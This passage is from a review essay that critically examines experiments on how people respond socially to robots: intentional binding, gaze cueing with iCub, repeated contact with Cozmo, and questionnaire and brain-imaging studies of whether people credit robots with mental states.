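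Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, tested this measure with 46 students in 23 pairs. Each student held a motorised arm that moved a cursor and transmitted forces to the hand. They used it to press a virtual button, then estimated the delay before a tone sounded. They did this alone, with the other student or with a computer. In the shared conditions, the cursor stayed midway between the two partners' positions, so each could feel the other pulling.

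On a scale from −3 to 3, reported agency averaged 2.6 when participants did the task alone, 0.2 with the other student and −2.2 with the computer. If binding tracked this experience, time estimates should have been shortest alone and longest with the computer. Instead, they averaged about 495 ms alone, 518 ms with the other student and 488 ms with the computer, and the overall differences were not reliable.

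In the human pairs, students who felt they had pressed the button intentionally gave shorter estimates, relative to their own when acting alone, than those who did not. Students who tended to lead the movement also showed stronger binding than those who followed.

Woolford and Suzuki found no comparable relationship with the computer, but their design gave them little chance of finding one. The computer chose a button at the start of each trial and pulled towards it whatever the student did. All but two students reported low agency, so too few reported high agency for a useful comparison. Their reports might have varied more with a computer that yielded to the student's pull. The computer also had no body or face, so the result does not show how people would respond to a humanoid robot.

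Woolford and Suzuki suggest that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the results of a movement. They cite an experiment in which people showed similar binding while passively watching a virtual copy of their own arm press a button. If they are right, equal binding with a robot and a human would not show that people experience the two as similar partners.

In an earlier experiment they describe, binding was weaker with a computer partner than with a human one, even when participants believed the computer was human. Wiese found the reverse, that changing the belief changed the response to the same photograph. People who are physically linked to a partner may rely more on how the partner moves than on what they have heard about that partner.

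### The missing human comparison

Kompatsiari's eye-contact studies had no human condition, as Wykowska acknowledges, so they show that a robot can engage attention, but not that it does so as a person would. The experiments by Willemse and Wykowska and by Morillo-Mendez and colleagues also had no human condition.

The 29.5 ms effect after eye contact with iCub is about twice the largest effect that Wiese and colleagues found for a human face, but the experiments differed too much to show that robots direct attention better than people do. iCub turned its whole head, while only the eyes moved in Wiese's photographs, and the delays were different.

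Running Kompatsiari's experiment with a person would be difficult, because an actor would have to hold a stranger's gaze for two seconds and then turn their head in 400 ms, over and over. Robots are useful because they can repeat such movements exactly, but this also makes it hard to test whether the results apply to interactions between people. One solution would be to record the actor's movements and have the robot reproduce them, including the irregularities. Both partners would then be equally variable, and any remaining differences would be easier to attribute to whether the partner was a human or a robot.

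### Living with a robot for several days

Most of these experiments took place in a single session, so researchers look for plasticity in studies of repeated contact. Cross, Riddoch and colleagues (2019) ran the Cozmo experiment mentioned earlier and reported it in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot*. Cozmo is a palm-sized robot that plays games and displays emotions through its movements and illuminated eyes.

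Participants took Cozmo home for five days and were told to interact with it for at least half an hour a day. Before and after, they watched videos in a scanner of a woman or a Cozmo apparently receiving painful or pleasant electrical stimulation. The woman was acting, and neither actually received any. The final analysis included 26 people, who spent an average of 192 minutes with the robot.

The researchers used repetition suppression, a technique that relies on a brain region usually responding less when it processes the same thing twice in a row. If people use overlapping mechanisms to respond to human and robot pain, seeing a woman in pain should reduce the response to a robot in pain immediately afterwards. This tests re-use more directly than checking whether the two responses are equally large.

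Cross and colleagues expected the overlap to increase after five days with Cozmo, but it did not change in any of the seven pain-related regions they examined. Participants did not feel closer to the robot either. Their median rating of how much they overlapped with it was 3 out of 7 both before and after. Excluding the six people who had spent less than two hours with Cozmo did not change the main result.

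Some brain responses did change. Before the week with Cozmo, part of the parietal cortex responded more strongly to the robot than to the woman, and this difference was smaller afterwards. This may be because the robot had become less novel. The study had no comparison group without a robot, so the change might also have come from seeing the same videos again.

In *One size fits all?*, Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026) had 32 people live with Cozmo for three days and tested whether they became more considerate towards it. In their task, a participant chooses one of three objects, such as two blue pens and a black one, knowing that a partner will choose next. Taking a blue pen is considerate because it leaves the partner a choice of colours. Participants did the task with Cozmo as the partner, and also without a partner to measure their own preferences.

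After three days, participants rated Cozmo as more human-like, but they did not make more considerate choices for its benefit. Those who saw it as more human-like tended to be less considerate, although this result fell just short of statistical significance.

In a second study, Nientimp and colleagues found a problem with the task. A separate group rated how useful its everyday objects would be to humans and to robots on a scale from 0 to 10, and the averages were 5.8 for humans and 1.3 for robots. A participant who took the only black pen may have assumed that Cozmo had no use for one. When the researchers switched to objects such as routers and USB keys, 200 people in an online experiment made considerate choices for robots as well as humans. None of them spent time with a robot, so it remains unclear whether contact would make people more considerate when the objects matter to both partners.

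Longer contact may have more effect. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* describes research by Laban and colleagues in which caregivers talked to a social robot for longer, and in more detail, after five weeks of interaction. People's behaviour towards a robot can therefore change with experience, but the caregivers could have just got used to that particular robot, without any change in an underlying social mechanism.

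The Cozmo studies may have missed smaller or slower changes, since both had modest samples and lasted less than a week. Even a positive result would not have established plasticity in Lövdén's sense, because both teams took their final measurements on the last day of contact and could not have known whether a change would last after the robot was gone.

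## Do people credit robots with mental states?

A person can follow a robot's gaze, or feel less in control of a task because a robot shares it, without thinking that the robot believes or wants anything. Mentalizing means attributing such mental states, and Wykowska finds only "a mixed picture" of whether people do this with robots. The question matters for her method as well as her thesis. Psychologists often test how people reason about other minds by asking them to keep track of someone's false belief. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* explains that researchers cannot adapt such tests to robots until they know whether people attribute mental states to robots.

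### Playing against a robot in a scanner

In *How do we think machines think?*, Chaminade, Rosset and colleagues (2012) scanned young men playing rock-paper-scissors against three supposed opponents: an experimenter, a small humanoid robot whose artificial intelligence supposedly used the results of earlier games to try to win, and a computer that chose at random. Participants saw a short video of the opponent before and after each round of five games. They were actually playing against nobody, and the experimenters had fixed the results in advance so that wins and losses were equally common against each opponent.

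The analysis covered 18 men and focused on the medial prefrontal cortex and the right temporo-parietal junction, two areas that researchers associate with mentalizing. Both responded more to the human than to the random computer, but neither responded reliably more to the robot than to the computer. Areas involved in attention, working memory and movement showed a graded pattern, with the response to the robot between those to the human and the computer. Chaminade and colleagues conclude that the mentalizing areas respond specifically to intentional agents.

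With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest response to the robot. Chaminade and colleagues also suggest that participants may have had no clear idea of how an artificial intelligence works, or may have had different ideas, so that averaging across the group hid their individual responses. An earlier scanner study, *Can Machines Think?* (Krach, Hegel and colleagues, 2008), found a more graded response in one of the same areas, the right temporo-parietal junction. Participants played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player decides whether to cooperate, against opponents that included a humanoid and a more functional-looking robot. According to Chaminade and colleagues, activity in this area increased with the opponent's human-likeness.

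Comparing a human opponent with a computer mixes two differences, because the human is a person and is also more likely to seem to be working out how to win. *Re-imaging the intentional stance* (2020) separates the two. Participants believed they were playing rock-paper-scissors against a professional player, a program that could analyse their strategy, or a human or computer that merely followed a script. Mentalizing areas of the brain responded more to the two active opponents than to the scripted ones. Only the right temporo-parietal junction and part of the medial frontal cortex responded more to humans than to computers.

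This makes it hard to argue that people use these areas only for other humans. They seem to use much of the same network for any opponent they think is trying to outwit them. But an active opponent also gives a player more to think about, and the temporo-parietal junction helps redirect attention, so activity there does not prove that participants attributed beliefs to a program. The program also had no body, so the result does not show what a robot's appearance would add.

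*Beyond human-likeness* (2024) describes a similar game with a human, a humanoid robot, a non-humanoid robot and a computer. The non-humanoid robot had a forklift instead of arms, but it had expressive eyes and could drive around the table. The humanoid had a more human shape, but its eyes were just lights. The study concludes that whether people attribute mental states to a robot depends more on how social it seems than on how human it looks. This is a problem for Wykowska's condition that a robot must resemble a human, at least if resemblance means shape. However, the two robots differed in many ways, so the study cannot show which difference caused the result.

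### Explaining what a robot does

In a 2008 study that Wykowska describes, Levin and colleagues asked participants to predict what a human, a robot or a computer would do in scenarios with open endings. Participants predicted behaviour that implied human-like mental processes significantly more often for the human than for the robot or the computer.

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, found a much smaller gap. They showed 90 people pictures and descriptions of eight behaviours, performed by either a person or a humanoid robot. In one, a character called Ellis makes a fantastic cake, and in another Ellis burns it. Participants rated how intentional, controllable and desirable the behaviour was, and how plausible they found seven types of explanation. The ratings were very similar for the person and the robot,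 but participants were less confident in their ratings of the robot. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, suggest this lower confidence may reflect some discomfort with explaining the robot's behaviour in this way.

The descriptions may also have influenced the ratings. Someone who reads that Ellis makes a cake already knows that Ellis is acting with a purpose, and only has to rate how well various explanations fit. In their 2019 study, De Graaf and Malle asked participants to read about a human's or a robot's behaviour and explain it in their own words. Wykowska reports that people again attributed intentions to robots much as they did to humans. This is stronger evidence because participants had to come up with the mental states themselves, though they were still explaining behaviour that someone else had described.

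### The Intentional Stance Questionnaire

Marchesi and colleagues, who include Wykowska, designed a questionnaire in which people choose between the intentional stance and the design stance. It has 34 scenarios, each with three photographs of iCub and two sentences describing what happens. In one scenario, iCub plays cards with a man. When the man looks away, iCub leans towards his cards, then returns to its original position. In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) gives the two descriptions as "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment". Participants move a slider towards whichever sentence they find more plausible. A score of 0 is completely mechanistic and 100 is completely mentalistic.

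The average score among 106 Italian speakers was 40.7. Marchesi and colleagues emphasise that this was significantly above 0, but this shows little, since someone who left every slider in the middle would have scored 50. The results for individual scenarios are more convincing. Nine of the 34 had averages above 50, and the highest was 78. People also tended to move the slider well towards one end or the other, so the overall average does not simply reflect indecision. Of the 89 participants with no experience of robots, 27 leaned towards mentalistic descriptions overall.

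Eight of the nine scenarios with averages above 50 showed a person with iCub. The number of people in a scene did not explain how scores grouped together in this study, but a similar division appeared in a larger one. In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) gave the questionnaire to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 scenarios that worked best together. These fell into two groups. Scenes in which iCub interacted with a human averaged 50.8, and scenes in which it was alone averaged 30.6. Perhaps seeing the robot with a person encourages people to treat it as having a mind. But the sentences also differed from scene to scene, and it may just be easier to write a convincing mentalistic description of an interaction.

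Differences between people may also affect their leanings. In 2020 Bossi and colleagues found that resting brain activity predicted whether a person would favour mentalistic or mechanistic descriptions of iCub. This suggests that the scores reflect more than responses to particular photographs. It does not show that people with high scores use the same mechanism for iCub as for a human.

Wykowska's 2020 essay cites the 2019 study as evidence that people give more mentalistic explanations for a human than for a robot, but the study did not establish that, because its questionnaire had no human comparison. Marchesi and colleagues tried to create a version with a human, but it did not work. Sentences about calibrating motors sounded absurd when applied to a person, and participants thought the human looked robotic. The average of 40.7 therefore describes how people see iCub, but not how much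 that differs from how they see one another.

### Why the studies disagree

Wykowska attributes the disagreement partly to the different tasks and measures, and partly to the different robots. Her group's questionnaire used iCub, while Thellman's study used Pepper, another humanoid. She also says that Chaminade's participants had to work out whether their opponent was a human or a program, but the experimenters told them.

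Her explanation is reasonable, but no single difference accounts for the pattern. Levin's team found a clear gap between humans and robots without measuring brain activity, and *Re-imaging the intentional stance* describes mentalizing areas responding to an active opponent whether it was a human or a program. The type of task may matter more than how researchers measure the response. The two studies that found similar responses to humans and robots asked people to explain behaviour they had already read about or seen. Levin's participants had to predict what would happen next, and Chaminade's had to anticipate their opponent's next move. With so few studies, this is only a possibility, but researchers could test it by giving the same participants both kinds of task.

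Wykowska's remedy of shared protocols across robots would first require researchers to agree on how to define and measure the intentional stance. Her group's replications in Singapore did not test different types of robot because they used another iCub. The questionnaire would also be difficult to use with very different machines. Marchesi and colleagues point out that many of its sentences refer to human-like behaviour such as looking, which makes no sense for a robot without eyes. A shared protocol would make results comparable, but it would not guarantee that they measure the intentional stance.

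### Starting from what people know about humans

In the 2021 essay, Wykowska draws on a theory by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo to explain why people would attribute mental states to a robot. People know a great deal about humans and very little about robots, so they begin by reasoning about a robot as they would about a human. As they learn how the system works, they may replace this reasoning with something more accurate. As Marchesi and colleagues summarise the theory, motivation also matters: people are more likely to see human characteristics in something when they want social contact or need to interact with it efficiently.

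This would explain how re-use can be common without being permanent. It also predicts that people who know more about robots will give fewer mentalistic descriptions. Marchesi's participants who had some familiarity with robots did score lower, at 36.7 compared with 41.5, but there were only 17 of them and the difference was not reliable.

A more direct test went against the theory. Spatola and colleagues reasoned that people who enjoy effortful thinking should be more willing to give up the familiar explanation and look for a mechanistic one. Instead, these people gave more mentalistic descriptions, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.26 for the two groups of scenarios. People who dislike uncertainty also gave more mentalistic descriptions, as the theory predicts. All these correlations were small, but the first result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people default to mentalistic descriptions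 unless they make the effort to correct them.

Chaminade's results are also hard to reconcile with the theory. If participants really had no clear idea of how the robot's artificial intelligence worked, they should have fallen back on reasoning about humans, yet their mentalizing areas did not respond reliably. Preschoolers presumably know even less about robots, and those in Manzi's study did not infer a robot's preference from its gaze. The theory can explain such cases if people recognise a robot as a machine early enough to stop themselves from treating it as human, but it then needs to specify when this happens.

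One limit Wykowska notes is that people attribute beliefs to robots more readily than pain or happiness. This is compatible with the intentional stance, which requires attributing beliefs and desires but not feelings. It also means that whether people credit robots with mental states depends on which states researchers ask about. Datteri describes a questionnaire by Mandell and colleagues that included a question about whether an agent would feel pain if it tripped and fell. Someone could answer no and still explain everything the agent does in terms of what it wants.

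The other limit is that people may treat robots as an out-group, a social group that people see as separate from their own. Spatola and colleagues point out that people with negative attitudes towards a human group tend to see its members as less rational and more machine-like. A weaker response to a robot might then reflect social distance rather than the absence of a social mechanism. This makes the re-use thesis harder to refute, because its supporters could attribute both weak and strong responses to social mechanisms. Comparing robots with human strangers from an out-group, as well as with familiar humans, would help distinguish the two explanations.

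### Does a mentalistic answer show re-use?

Participants can choose the sentence about cheating without believing that iCub has a mind. People say that a computer doesn't want to start, or that a cartoon triangle is chasing a circle, but few mean it literally. Participants may also adjust their answers to the situation. Datteri imagines someone who prefers the mentalistic sentence but avoids it for fear of looking naive to the experimenter.

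The best defence of the questionnaire is that it does not need to measure what people really believe. A person can take the intentional stance towards a system while thinking that it has no mental states. Datteri criticises the questionnaire but accepts that its failure to distinguish sincere beliefs from useful fictions rarely matters to the research. Marchesi and colleagues wanted only a baseline for iCub, so that researchers could later test whether changing the robot's behaviour or appearance changed the score. A consistent scale can show such differences even if nobody knows exactly what a score of 40 means.

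The claim that people re-use social reasoning for robots can be defended in the same way. If a person works out what iCub will do by the same reasoning they use for a human, they are re-using that reasoning whether or not they think iCub has a mind. But the claim depends on how people reach their answers, and the questionnaire provides weaker evidence about that.

The two kinds of description are less distinct than the scale implies. In another scenario, a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her. In the mentalistic sentence, iCub understood that she wanted the ball, and in the mechanistic one, it tracked her hand movements. Datteri argues that tracking already implies an internal representation of the hand, which is arguably a kind of mental state. Marchesi's preliminary tests support his concern. Fourteen volunteers with philosophy degrees rated draft sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic)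 to 10 (totally mentalistic), and the sentences meant to be mechanistic averaged 4.3. Marchesi and colleagues therefore rewrote 15 pairs.

Datteri's main objection is that the intentional stance also involves treating the system as rational, which the questionnaire does not measure. If someone thinks a robot vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and believes that its docking station is in the kitchen, they still cannot predict what it will do without an assumption about how these mental states lead to action. They could assume that the robot will do whatever makes most sense given what it wants and believes, or that it follows a fixed rule by which a robot in that state always turns towards the kitchen.

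Both assumptions lead to the same prediction until something goes wrong. If a chair blocks the kitchen door, someone who expects the robot to be rational will expect it to look for another way in, while someone who assumes it follows a fixed rule may expect it to keep bumping into the chair. Both might say that the robot wants to recharge, and both would choose the mentalistic sentence in a questionnaire. But the second person is using mental vocabulary to describe a machine, which Datteri calls taking a mentalistic design stance. He thinks ordinary people may well reason about robots in this way, although nobody has yet shown how common it is.

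An experiment with infants suggests how researchers could test whether people credit robots with mental states. In 1995 Gergely and colleagues repeatedly showed 12-month-olds a ball taking a curved path to its destination. One group saw the ball go around an obstacle in its way, while the other saw it take the same path with the obstacle behind it, where the detour was unnecessary. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants in the first group were more surprised when the ball took the familiar curved path than when it went straight. They seemed to expect it to take the most efficient route rather than repeat its earlier movement.

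Datteri asks whether researchers could adapt this method to robots. Adults could watch a robot and a human each go around an obstacle, then predict what each would do once the obstacle was gone. If they expected the human to go straight and the robot to repeat the detour, they would be reasoning differently about the two, even if they often said that the robot wanted to get there. The method would also allow the comparison with humans that Marchesi and colleagues could not create, because predictions about a path sound natural for both people and robots.
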